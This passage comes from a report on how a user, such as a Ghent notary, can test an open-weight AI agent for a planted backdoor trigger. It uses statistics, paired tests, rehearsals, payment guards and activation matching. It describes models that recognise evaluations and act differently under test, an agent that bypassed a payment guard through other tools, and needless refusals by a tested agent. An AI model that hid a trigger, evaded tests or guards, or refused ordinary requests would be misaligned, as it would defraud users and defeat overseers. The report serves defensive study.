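Rewording a test does not solve the problem. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models from seven families, found that the internal signals of test recognition persisted when the researchers rewrote the prompts. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), larger models also rely less on a question's format and more on its context to recognize a test. This is a particular problem for invented profiles, because giving a fictional notary a believable history takes much more work than removing a multiple-choice format.

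Testers also can't count on the model to mention that it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

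A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. The same paper cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models that remarked on being in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and that a model can be good at one and poor at the other. These findings give some reason to trust tests of ordinary models, but less reason to trust tests for planted behaviour, because an attacker can train a model to behave differently when it recognises a test. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained such a model for research.

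An attacker still can't rely on the model to recognize tests. A model that misclassifies one pair in five will sometimes classify a real notary as a test and leave the payment unaltered, so the attacker misses a theft. It will also sometimes classify a test as real use. If only one in five of a tester's scenes passes as real, the tester needs five times as many scenes, which is manageable for someone who has already guessed the rest of the condition. A tester who repeats a single artificial scene is more likely to miss the trigger, because a scene that looks like a test once will probably look like one every time.

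## What a clean published result tells a particular user

Most published tests don't imitate any particular user. Suppose a community tester sends a model 10,000 inputs, checks every answer and finds nothing harmful. A model that fails on one input in a million would usually pass this test, so a clean result can only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

### The 3/n limit

If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that still gives a clean run at least 5% of the time is

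*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a model gives no harmful answers in 10,000 tests, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.03% at 95% confidence. That is low for a single answer, but an agent that handles 4,000 inputs a year could give its owner one harmful answer a year and still be within the limit.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, says readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same applies to tests of AI models, where the limit doubles to 0.06% if the tester recognises only half of the harmful answers.

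The limit holds only for inputs like those in the test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, but *n* is then the number of people in the subgroup. If 40 of the tester's 10,000 inputs were written as if by a notary, the limit for notaries would be 3/40, or 7.5%. If none were, the test sets no limit for notaries, and the model could fail them every time.

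Testers who try many procedures and report the best result need more clean tests. A tester with one fixed procedure needs 59 clean results in a row to show that a failure rate is below 5%. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on deciding when to trust an image classifier, compares many procedures and divides its allowance for error by 315 to compensate, so it needs 171. The paper notes that even then, the result guarantees nothing if the inputs change in arbitrary ways.

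Developers also rarely stop at the first failure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, consider a developer who deals with each problem as it appears and keeps testing until new kinds of failure seem unlikely. Their method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new kind of failure, and the limit stays valid no matter when the developer stops. They extend the method to cases where test inputs differ from real ones in a known way. For example, if notaries make up 1% of tests and 2% of use, the developer can count their results double, but this correction doesn't work if the tests include no notaries.

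### Updating on a clean result

A user may care less about the failure rate than about whether the model has a trigger at all. Suppose the user starts with a 1% probability that it does. This figure is an assumption, and a reasonable one might be much lower for a well-known company's model than for an anonymous upload. If any test that meets the trigger would expose it, and a safe model always passes, the probability after *n* clean tests is

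0.01(1 − ε)^*n* / (0.01(1 − ε)^*n* + 0.99)

After 10,000 clean tests, the answer depends almost entirely on ε, the share of test inputs that meet the trigger:

| ε | Probability that the model has a trigger |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.91% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.00% |

The user doesn't know ε, so a sensible initial estimate covers several possible values. If the 1% is split evenly between a trigger in the first row and one in the last, the clean tests practically eliminate the first possibility and leave the second unchanged. The total probability falls to about 0.5%, nearly all of it for the narrow trigger.

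However, a narrow trigger probably targets someone else. If a notary puts the chance that the model has such a trigger at 1%, and the chance that it targets notaries is 1 in 1,000, the combined probability is 1 in 100,000. On a transfer of 300,000 euros, that is an expected loss of about three euros. Phoning to check the payee's account number would be a proportionate precaution, and it also protects against ordinary fraud.

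### Faults and triggers that published tests catch

The first row of the table strongly supports published tests. One volunteer can run 10,000 inputs cheaply, and everyone who downloads the model benefits. These tests also quickly find faults that affect many users, such as insecure code or needless refusals.

A clean run also puts an upper limit on the likely misfire rate. If 10,000 varied inputs produce no harmful answers, the rate on such inputs is probably below 0.03%. Some of Pallakonda's date-triggered agents misfired far more often than that.

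Crude tampering can show up even in tests that don't include the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted backdoors in six open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Most of the models behaved normally without the trigger word, and accuracy on three standard benchmarks hardly changed. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. Ordinary jailbreak prompts also got past the tampered models' safety rules more easily. Trying thousands of words from the models' vocabularies often revealed the trigger.

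Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is easy to tell that these models are odd in some way but hard to find the trigger reliably. They measured the changes by comparing the models with versions trained the same way but without the planted examples. A community tester wouldn't have those versions. They also knew what behaviour to look for. They expect the word search to fail on more sophisticated triggers, and a list of single words would miss a condition that combines an occupation, a city and a payment.

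Participants in a public competition have a reason to try what others haven't, so their tests should overlap less than those of fifty people who run the same benchmark. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a competition in which participants tried to develop new attacks on AI agents.

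### How an average hides a target

Published results often come as a single score. Suppose a million people use a model that answers well 95% of the time, and a trigger ruins every answer for 50 of them. The overall score falls to 94.995%. With 10,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about 0.2 points, more than 40 times the size of the drop. A tester would need roughly 165 million questions for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, even if they knew exactly what the score should be without the trigger.

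A real trigger would be even harder to detect. If it affects only the 1.5% of a notary's inputs that concern large transfers, the overall score falls by 0.00007 points. Likewise, readers could learn nothing about clients in Tibet from CrowdStrike's overall baseline for DeepSeek-R1.

Separate scores for different groups help if the groups match the trigger. Suppose the million users include 100 notaries, and the 50 affected users are all notaries. The score for notaries alone would be 47.5%, an obvious failure. The score for a group of 10,000 legal professionals that includes them would be 94.5%, which looks normal. Reporting severe failures separately also helps, because otherwise a stolen payment and a clumsy sentence can each count as one bad answer.

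### Two published tests

Greenwood (2026) tested an AI agent's loyalty directly in *Loyal Agent Evals*, an evaluation for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative. It used 47 requests, 40 from consumers and 7 from businesses. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Its prompt listed duties like those a trustee owes a client, such as disclosing conflicts of interest and asking for confirmation before a purchase. A second model, GPT-4o, judged whether each reply matched the behaviour Greenwood expected.

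The agent passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. It never put a seller's interests first. The seven consumer failures were all needless refusals. For example, when asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that it could only carry out transactions.

Only three of the 47 scenarios tested a conflict of interest, and the agent passed all three. The 3/*n* approximation is too inaccurate for so few tests, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% on the failure rate. The conflict was also stated openly. In one example, the request mentions a 3% commission on sales from Samsung and Best Buy. These scenarios show whether a model follows a stated rule, but they don't test for a loyalty that the model conceals.

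A clean result can mislead by counting passes on scenarios that didn't test the behavior. In December 2025, the conflict check recorded a pass for a scenario that had no sign of a conflict, with the comment "No compensation detected". Greenwood corrected this, and the check now returns "not applicable" for 44 of the 47 scenarios. The check for confirmation before a purchase still has a similar problem. Its 47 passes out of 47 include requests with nothing to confirm, such as one for a restaurant recommendation.

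One of the user's files set a limit of $200 per purchase, approved Apple and Amazon as sellers and ruled out subscriptions that renew automatically. The printed examples also mention a few tastes, such as vegan food and quiet restaurants, but no occupation, home city or bank balance. The agent only wrote replies and had no access to accounts. A notary can therefore learn something about how the model handles instructions, but nothing about how it behaves when 300,000 euros are involved. Greenwood doesn't claim otherwise, and describes the pass rates as properties of these 47 scenarios.

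CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is closer to the situation of someone running an open-weight agent. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. CAISI gave it simulated email, calendar and document tools, then hid instructions in the material it read to see whether an outsider could take control of it. For each combination of four kinds of attack goal and three places to hide the instructions, CAISI used the most effective of 31 public attacks, and none succeeded.

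CAISI also used an automated system to develop new attacks, but only for one goal and one place to hide the attack. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American models.

For the notary, this is good evidence about emails from strangers, at least those that use a known attack, but not about a trigger keyed to the notary's own circumstances. CAISI doesn't describe the simulated owner, and the tools didn't include a bank account. The test material is private, so outsiders can't check whether any document mentioned a notary.

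Other government tests don't measure loyalty. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for instance, measures how well a model can hack. A person who wants to know whether a model will act in their interest may therefore learn very little from a headline that a government has tested it.

### Complaints that nobody can reproduce

A targeted user who notices something wrong may have trouble convincing anyone. Suppose all 50 affected notaries complain, and so does 1 in 1,000 of the roughly one million other users, because the model made an ordinary mistake in advising them. The developer then has about 1,050 complaints, and fewer than 5% of them concern the trigger.

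A developer checking a complaint might remove the private details, run the question again and get a sensible answer. That would happen whether the user had met a one-off mistake or a trigger that depended on the removed details. Failing to reproduce the problem therefore gives no reason to doubt the user, although it will probably look like one.

Replaying the complete input is far more informative. If a trigger activates 90% of the time, ten clean replays on the same weights and settings would practically rule it out. But the complete input may contain clients' names, emails and bank details, which a notary has a duty to keep confidential. A screenshot exposes less of this information, but anyone can fake one or get the same bad advice by asking for it.

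Britain's Post Office scandal shows how badly users can fare in this position, although nobody had planted the software errors involved. From 1999, people who ran local branches reported unexplained shortfalls in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The Post Office told many of them that nobody else had the problem. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data before the High Court found in 2019 that errors in the software could cause such shortfalls.

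The branch managers couldn't inspect Horizon or most of its records. The owner of a self-hosted agent is better off, because the weights and any saved inputs are on their own computer.

Complaints are also much more convincing when pooled. If notaries are 1 in 10,000 users, the 1,000 or so mistaken complaints should include about 0.1 from notaries, so 50 from notaries could not plausibly be chance. But someone has to collect the complaints and record each person's occupation. With an open-weight model, users may have nobody to complain to, and each of the 50 notaries may conclude that the model made a mistake.

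### Donated data and test accounts

Researchers who study online platforms have long faced a similar problem, because search engines and video sites show different things to different people. They have asked real users to donate records of what they see and have set up test accounts with invented histories.

Hannák, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2013) used both real and artificial accounts in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*. They recruited 200 people to run a set of Google searches from their own accounts, and compared the results with the same searches run without those accounts. On average, personalisation changed 11.7% of the results. To find out why, the researchers created accounts that differed in one respect at a time, such as age, gender or browsing history. Only being logged in and the user's network address had a measurable effect. Those two factors may explain most of the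 personalisation the real users saw, but changing one factor at a time would miss any effect that depends on a combination of them.

Donated data includes real combinations of facts, but only those of the people who volunteer. Mozilla's 2021 study of YouTube recommendations used a browser extension that about 37,000 people had installed, a huge sample for this kind of research. If 50 users in a million are targets, a random sample of that size would contain about two of them, with a 15% chance of containing none. The chance of including even one is 1% for a sample of 200 people, as in the Google study, and 0.4% for the 80 people who donated their ChatGPT histories to Dash and colleagues.

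Mozilla's volunteers also had to notice a video and report that they regretted watching it. People can do that with an offensive video, but not with slightly worse legal advice, since they never see what another user would have received. Volunteers are also seldom typical users. A notary who keeps confidential files on the computer is among the people least likely to install a research tool that records the screen.

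Platforms can also shut such research down. In August 2021, Facebook, citing privacy, disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected the political advertisements that volunteers were shown. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot cut off people who run it themselves.

### What a test report should disclose

A reader can judge whether a result is relevant only if the report describes the circumstances of the test. The two evaluations above do this to different degrees:

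| Item | Loyal Agents evaluation | CAISI's hijacking test of GLM-5.2 | What the Ghent notary needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | gpt-4o-mini, exact version not fixed | GLM-5.2, 8-bit version | The file on the notary's computer |
| User profiles | One set of limits and preferences | No description | A notary in Ghent |
| Tools and accounts | None | Simulated email, calendar and documents | Email, files and a bank account |
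| Sums at stake | $200 limit per purchase | None given | More than 250,000 euros |
| Dates | Run in April 2026 | Report dated July 2026 | The dates of planned transfers |
| Number of runs | 47 scenarios, with an earlier run for comparison | 12 combinations of goal and hiding place | Enough runs with this profile |

A user needs more than the model's name to know whether a published result applies to their copy. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the set-up. It used the 8-bit version, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory, because Z.ai seems to serve that version itself. It warns that the model may give different results through other companies' services. A user who runs a 4-bit copy, or one that a stranger has retrained, is using a model that CAISI didn't test.

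Results also go out of date quickly. In August 2026, about five weeks after the date on CAISI's report, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as the one CAISI tested, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The shared base makes the older test somewhat informative, but later training could have added or removed a trigger. Some users can't tell which test applies to them because, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns in a joint report on Chinese models, companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from.

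The date the tester ran the model and the date the model was given both matter, but a trigger like the one in Pallakonda's agents depends only on the date the model was given.

Evaluators should report the number of runs for each profile as well as the total, because 10,000 runs may include only a handful for any one kind of user. They should also explain who or what judged the answers, and what assumptions they made in generalising from the test to other uses. NIST's guidance document AI 800-3 makes the related argument that evaluations are more statistically sound when evaluators state the model behind their analysis.

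If testers publish their exact test profiles, an attacker can build a trigger that does not fire on those profiles. Testers can reduce this risk by publishing the kinds of occupation, place and payment they covered while keeping the names, documents and wording private. The notary could then see whether the tests included Belgian property sales, and an attacker would still have to guess what the test inputs looked like.

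## Tests a user can run with their own data

The Ghent notary can test the agent on Belgian property sales without waiting for a tester to cover them. The agent already receives the profile, emails and bank records that a tester would have to invent. Because the model runs on the notary's computer, the tests can use this data without disclosing it to anyone. CrowdStrike similarly advises companies to test an agent thoroughly in the environment where it will work rather than rely on generic benchmarks.

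### Changing one fact

The basic method is a *paired test*, which compares a model's answers to two inputs that differ in one personal fact:

1. Save the complete input from a real task, including the system prompt, memory, retrieved documents and tool results.
2. Choose an outcome that is easy to score, such as the account number the agent puts on a payment.
3. Copy the input and change one fact that should not affect the outcome. Change it everywhere, because an old email signature could still meet the trigger.
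4. Make another copy that keeps every fact but rewords a similar amount of text.
5. Run each version many times at the agent's usual settings, without access to real payments or email.
6. Score the answers without knowing which version produced them, then compare the rates.

The test works best when the changed fact doesn't affect the correct advice. Moving the notary from Ghent to Brussels changes the tax on a property sale, so the advice ought to change too. Bruges is a better choice because it is in the same tax region as Ghent.

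The reworded copy shows how often answers change when the meaning stays the same. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only reworded a sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, so the first figure is not evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender. Heavier rewording changed more answers, so the two copies should differ from the original by similar amounts.

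The reworded copy also helps with models that recognise tests. If a hidden behaviour disappears after any edit, including rewording, the model may be reacting to signs of editing rather than to the changed fact.

Users need to repeat each test even at a temperature of 0. That setting is meant to remove randomness, but *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) notes that the output is still not fully reproducible.

### How many runs a paired test needs

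Suppose the user wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the two versions go wrong at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs per version is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For CrowdStrike's rates of 19% and 27.2%, this gives about 410 runs per version, or 820 in total. At 30 seconds a run, the test takes just under seven hours.

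Planted triggers are usually much easier to detect. If the behaviour appears 90% of the time with the trigger and never without it, five runs of each version are enough. There is a 92% chance that at least four of the five triggered runs show the behaviour, and the difference between four out of five and none out of five is significant at the 5% level.

A test with an unreliable grader needs more runs. CrowdStrike used a language model to grade its code, and the grader was right on 91% of the 85 answers that a person also checked. If such a grader errs equally often in both directions, true rates of 19% and 27.2% appear only 6.7 points apart, and the test needs about 700 runs per version. The grader should also run locally, since sending the answers to a hosted model could disclose the private facts. For account numbers, a short program that compares digits is better than a local or hosted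 model.

For questions with a few fixed answers, a user with an open-weights model can take a shortcut and read the probability the model gives each answer. This reveals shifts too small to change the most likely answer, such as a fall from 95% to 85% for "yes". Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in 4,472 biographies and asked Qwen3-32B whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did, but the probabilities clearly shifted away from "professor" when the biography described a woman. This method doesn't work for long, free-form advice.

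Testing more facts raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 harmless facts and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one is 64%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each fact is tested at 0.25%. The runs needed for CrowdStrike's rates then rise from 410 to about 780 per version. Twenty changed versions and one shared original take about 16,400 runs, or almost six days at the same speed.

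Skipping these precautions can produce findings that don't hold up. Yang and colleagues reanalysed a published medical experiment with a rewording control and a correction for multiple tests, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, none of them involving gender. A user can save time by screening all the facts with a few runs each, then testing only the most suspicious ones on fresh runs.

### Triggers that need several facts

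A trigger that requires three facts stops working when any one of them changes. This makes the trigger hard for outsiders to find, but a user whose real input already contains all three can test for it by changing one fact at a time.

The starting point matters. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) starts with a fixed medical case and adds one phrase about the patient at a time, a method that would miss the notary trigger. A user who starts with the full input and changes one fact at a time would get results like these invented ones:

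| Version of the input | Trigger met? | Harmful answers in 8 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 7 |
| Notary becomes accountant | No | 0 |
| Ghent becomes Bruges | No | 0 |
| €300,000 becomes €3,000 | No | 0 |
| Different bank | Yes | 7 |
| Same facts, reworded | Yes | 8 |

The three changes that stop the harmful answers show what the condition is. Checking 30 facts this way takes about 250 runs, or two hours. A result of seven harmful answers against none is still significant after correcting for 30 tests.

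This test works only if the saved task meets the trigger, so the notary should start with tasks that involve large transfers. A trigger that accepts any Flemish city would still fire if the city were changed to Bruges, so it helps to try several replacements. Conditions that require the model's judgment are harder still to test. If the model infers wealth from dozens of purchases, removing one may change almost nothing.

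### Rehearsing a large payment

A new user may have no past task that resembles the payment they are worried about. They can instead rehearse the payment on a copy of the agent with simulated accounts.

*AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a suitable environment for privacy tests. It runs real open-source email, chat and calendar software, filled with invented records, on an isolated network. Each run starts with a fresh agent and reloaded records, so nothing carries over between runs. Five models completed about 99% of 389 tasks in it. The environment has no bank, so the notary would have to add a simulated one. The notary would also have to set the clock tool to the planned payment date.

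If the hidden behaviour appears in 30% of triggered runs, ten rehearsals that meet the trigger's conditions have a 97% chance of showing it at least once. If none of the ten shows it, the upper limit on its rate is 26% at 95% confidence, but only for payments like the one rehearsed.

A test may differ from the real event. Ghosh (2026) studied a similar problem in *Proof-Gated Signing*, which looks at AI agents that control cryptocurrency wallets. A safety check that simulated each transaction before signing missed all 50 attacks in which conditions changed between the simulation and the real transaction. In one type of attack, a trading contract worked normally during the simulation, and the attacker then replaced its code. A language model reviewing these transactions approved two of five without the simulation result and all five with it, so the clean result gave false reassurance.

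A rehearsal could mislead the notary in the same way if, for example, the trigger depends on an email that arrives on the morning of the sale. The notary can reduce this risk by copying the agent's complete state just before the payment and rehearsing from that copy. The account and amount in the real payment should then match the rehearsed ones exactly.

The user also has to recognise bad advice. A wrong account number is obvious to anyone who checks it. A notary would probably notice a bad clause in a deed, but might well accept bad advice about securing the office network.

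### Withholding facts

Users can also reduce the harm from a trigger without finding it. The simplest way is to leave the facts that would activate it out of the input.

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much personal detail could be removed from real chat messages without making the answers worse. The share was 85.7% for GPT-5 and 69.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 19.3% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. Someone who runs a very small model at home can therefore withhold fewer details before the answers get worse.

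Removing even one required fact disables the trigger. If a trigger requires three facts and the user has an independent 69.9% chance of deleting each one, all three remain only 2.7% of the time. If the chance is 19.3%, all three remain 53% of the time. These figures are optimistic, because an attacker can choose facts that the task needs, such as the amount of a transfer.

A model might still guess a missing fact from the rest of the text. In one of the chat collections that Zhou and colleagues used, a model's first guess at a location was right 89.8% of the time before editing and 2.2% afterwards. For occupation, the rate fell from 85.4% to 8.0%. The guessing models dated from 2024 and had only one message, whereas an agent may have years of email.

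Agents also fetch facts themselves, and an email needed for a task can also contain facts that aren't needed. Wang and Zhang tested a check that stops agents from sending out unnecessary personal information. It cut the share of tasks with a leak from 46.8% to 19.7%, while average helpfulness barely changed, from 2.60 to 2.59 on a three-point scale. But because the check acts on outgoing messages, the model still receives every record it requests, and a trigger could still fire.

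Protecting against triggers requires a filter in front of the model. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one such system, AirGapAgent, which gives an agent only the data its task requires. It is hard to work out what an ordinary request requires before the agent starts. In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, Schneier (2025) proposes keeping personal data in a separate store, where the user decides which parts each AI system can read.

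A notary in Ghent who uses OpenClaw can start by deleting "notary, Ghent" from the profile file. The agent's help will then be less personal. Without the city, it may apply the wrong region's tax rules, and the notary will have to supply the location whenever it matters.

### Asking another model

A trigger planted in one model is unlikely to exist in another that a different company trained independently. The user can ask both models the same question and investigate if the answers differ.

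However, it is hard to confirm that two models are independent. A model made by retraining another may carry the same trigger, and CrowdStrike found that a model trained on R1's answers shared R1's biases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

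Ordinary mistakes are often shared even by unrelated models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, both accept 1% when their errors are independent, 3.3% when ρ is 0.26 and 4.2% when it is 0.36.

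The study measured those two correlations in 15 open-weight models, using each model's internal activity to infer its judgements. The average was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and it was slightly higher when the judgements were inferred another way. The accuracy of the second model therefore matters at least as much as who made it.

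Shared errors are a serious problem in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Overlapping training data is one likely cause, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

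Agreement between two models is better evidence against a planted trigger than against an ordinary mistake. If the second model is hosted, the notary should remove clients' details before querying it, because the query would otherwise disclose what the local agent was keeping private.

### Checking the payment itself

A *transaction guard* is a separate program that checks each payment an agent requests and blocks those that break its rules. The check doesn't depend on why the agent requested the payment, so it can stop a theft whether the cause is a hidden trigger, a malicious email or a mistake.

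*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested a guard with fixed rules in a simulated bank. The test replayed 4,371 attacks, written by people for a competition with prize money, against 14 recent models. At the three levels where the rules allowed only certain recipients, the agents sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the guard and in none of 69,297 runs with it. Of the guarded runs, 25,370 still included a successful payment.

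The evidence is narrow for the number of runs, because a single competitor's session produced 67 of the 140 forbidden transfers. If each session counts as one observation, the upper limit on the guarded failure rate is 0.38%. Uchibeke's company sells the guard, although the data are public. None of the models had a planted trigger, but in an earlier live test, described in *Before the Tool Call* (2026), participants did convince the agent that improper transfers were legitimate and urgent. The guard still refused those transfers because the amount or recipient broke a rule.

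Ghosh compared several checks on 260 scripted cryptocurrency scenarios, 140 of them harmful. Ghosh's own guard simulates a transaction and sets limits on its result, and the wallet cancels the transaction if the real result breaks them. The language-model reviewer judged only 120 of the scenarios:

| Check | Harmful scenarios stopped | Harmless scenarios allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh's guard | 93.6% | 97.5% |
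| List of approved recipients and contracts | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Simulation without limits on the real result | 57.9% | 97.5% |
| Review by a language model | 58.3% | 85% |

All nine attacks that got past Ghosh's guard were slow drains, in which each trade lost too little to break the rule for a single transaction. A cap on total losses kept the damage to at most $4,760 per session. Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, so the 93.6% result doesn't predict how well the guard would stop real thefts. Bank customers usually can't make a transfer cancel itself, so the notary has to use simpler rules.

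A list of approved payees is the most obvious rule, but it suits a notary badly because most property sales involve a seller the notary has never paid before. In a banking test in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), such a list blocked all seven payments and account changes that agents attempted on an attacker's behalf. It also cut success on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%, because it refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

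*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, has a more suitable rule: the owner reviews the first payment to any new payee. It also supports a per-transaction maximum and a minimum balance. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends enforcing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible. For a bank account, that means using the bank's own settings where they exist. The agent must also have no other way to pay. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in command-line and web tools switched on, the model used those and never went through the guard.

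The owner should review the transfer on a separate device that the agent can't control, because the Bybit signers approved a transfer on a misleading display. The notary can phone the seller on a number obtained in person, then compare the account number with the one in the bank's own phone app. Using an account number copied from the agent's summary would make the check depend on the agent.

A payment check won't catch bad legal advice, or a payment to an approved recipient that the notary had no reason to make. But it prevents other losses with little effort. At three minutes a call, checking all 60 of the notary's large transfers takes three hours a year.

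## Inspecting the weights and training data

Paired tests and rehearsals can reveal a hidden trigger only if an input meets its condition. An investigator with the model's weights can also examine the model's internals. If the trigger leaves traces there when the model processes other inputs, the investigator might find it without knowing the condition in advance.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques on a benchmark of poisoned models, including one with a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a model as poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

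### Activation matching

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Haselhorst and colleagues, who built the models that target federal employees and people in distress, use these numbers to look for hidden conditions. Their method is *activation matching*:

1. Take a public model that is presumably clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts.
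2. Run both models on a wider set of prompts and measure how much their activations differ.
3. Read the prompts with the largest differences.

Ordinary prompts almost never meet a narrow trigger. The reference model therefore learns to copy the suspect's normal processing, but not the part that checks for the trigger. One of the two scores for a prompt *x* is

s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_ref(x), h_sus(x))]

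where the sum runs over the layers, and h_ref and h_sus are the two models' activations at the last token of the prompt. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a perfect match scores 0. This measurement comes before the suspect has written anything, so the hidden behaviour doesn't have to appear and nobody has to recognise it.

Prompts that merely resemble the trigger also get high scores. To test this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts without telling it that any model had a trigger, and ranked the groups by score. The ranking score below runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the top ten groups match the most relevant ones. A random order would score about 0.02 or less. The last column gives the number of standard deviations above the average group.

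| Trigger | Ranking score | Related groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.74 | Harry Potter in general (6.2), obsession with a fictional franchise (3.0) |
| Acute distress | 0.62 | Recent death of a parent (6.8), serious diagnosis in the family (6.4) |
| Overtly racist prompt | 0.54 | Hostile remarks about Black people (8.3), white nationalist views (4.1) |
| Federal affiliation and a policy question | 0.32 | Education policy (3.1), claiming to be a civil rights lawyer (3.0) |

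The distress result is the most encouraging for detecting context triggers. Nearly all of its top groups were about grief, anxiety or depression, and an investigator who read them would almost certainly notice the theme.

The federal trigger was harder to find, but its two parts stood out separately. One was a question about policy and the other was a claim to hold an official-sounding role, although neither reliably sets off the behaviour alone. If this holds for other combined conditions, an investigator could test each fact separately instead of every combination. With 400 occupations, 600 places and 10 ranges of payment, that would take 1,010 groups of prompts instead of 2.4 million.

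However, the signal for the two halves was weak. If the scores follow a bell curve, chance alone would put about one group in 518 more than three standard deviations above the average. An investigator who didn't know the answer would see education policy and civil rights lawyers mixed in with irrelevant groups, and might not connect them. A three-part condition, like the notary's, could be even harder to identify, but the researchers didn't test one.

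The test was also easier than a real search in one respect. The researchers asked for a few groups of prompts because those groups were close to a trigger, reasoning that any large collection would contain something similar. That is plausible for prompts about Harry Potter and bereavement, but less so for prompts about Belgian property sales.

Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to use ordinary prompts to find a trigger that is unlike any of them, such as an arbitrary memorised string. An account number is probably much the same. The method can still show that a model has been tampered with. In two models with a secret password that switched off their safety rules, the prompts that stood out were requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and threats. These showed that someone had altered the models' refusals, but didn't reveal the password.

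The ranking scores depend heavily on the reference model. When a Llama model served as the reference for two of the Qwen models, the scores fell from 0.54–0.62 to at most 0.13. For the distress trigger, one version of the score put no relevant group in the top ten. An investigator therefore needs a clean model closely related to the suspected one. This is easy to find if an outsider has retrained a well-known model, but harder if the company that made the original is under suspicion.

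The researchers also tried the method on ordinary released models. In Qwen2.5-7B, topics that are politically sensitive in China ranked first among 518 groups. A similar comparison of two Llama 2 models showed no such effect, so Qwen's later training seems to be the cause. In an early 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, no relevant group reached the top ten. The method can't show whether a company intended such a difference, so it would not have settled the argument over DeepSeek-R1's code.

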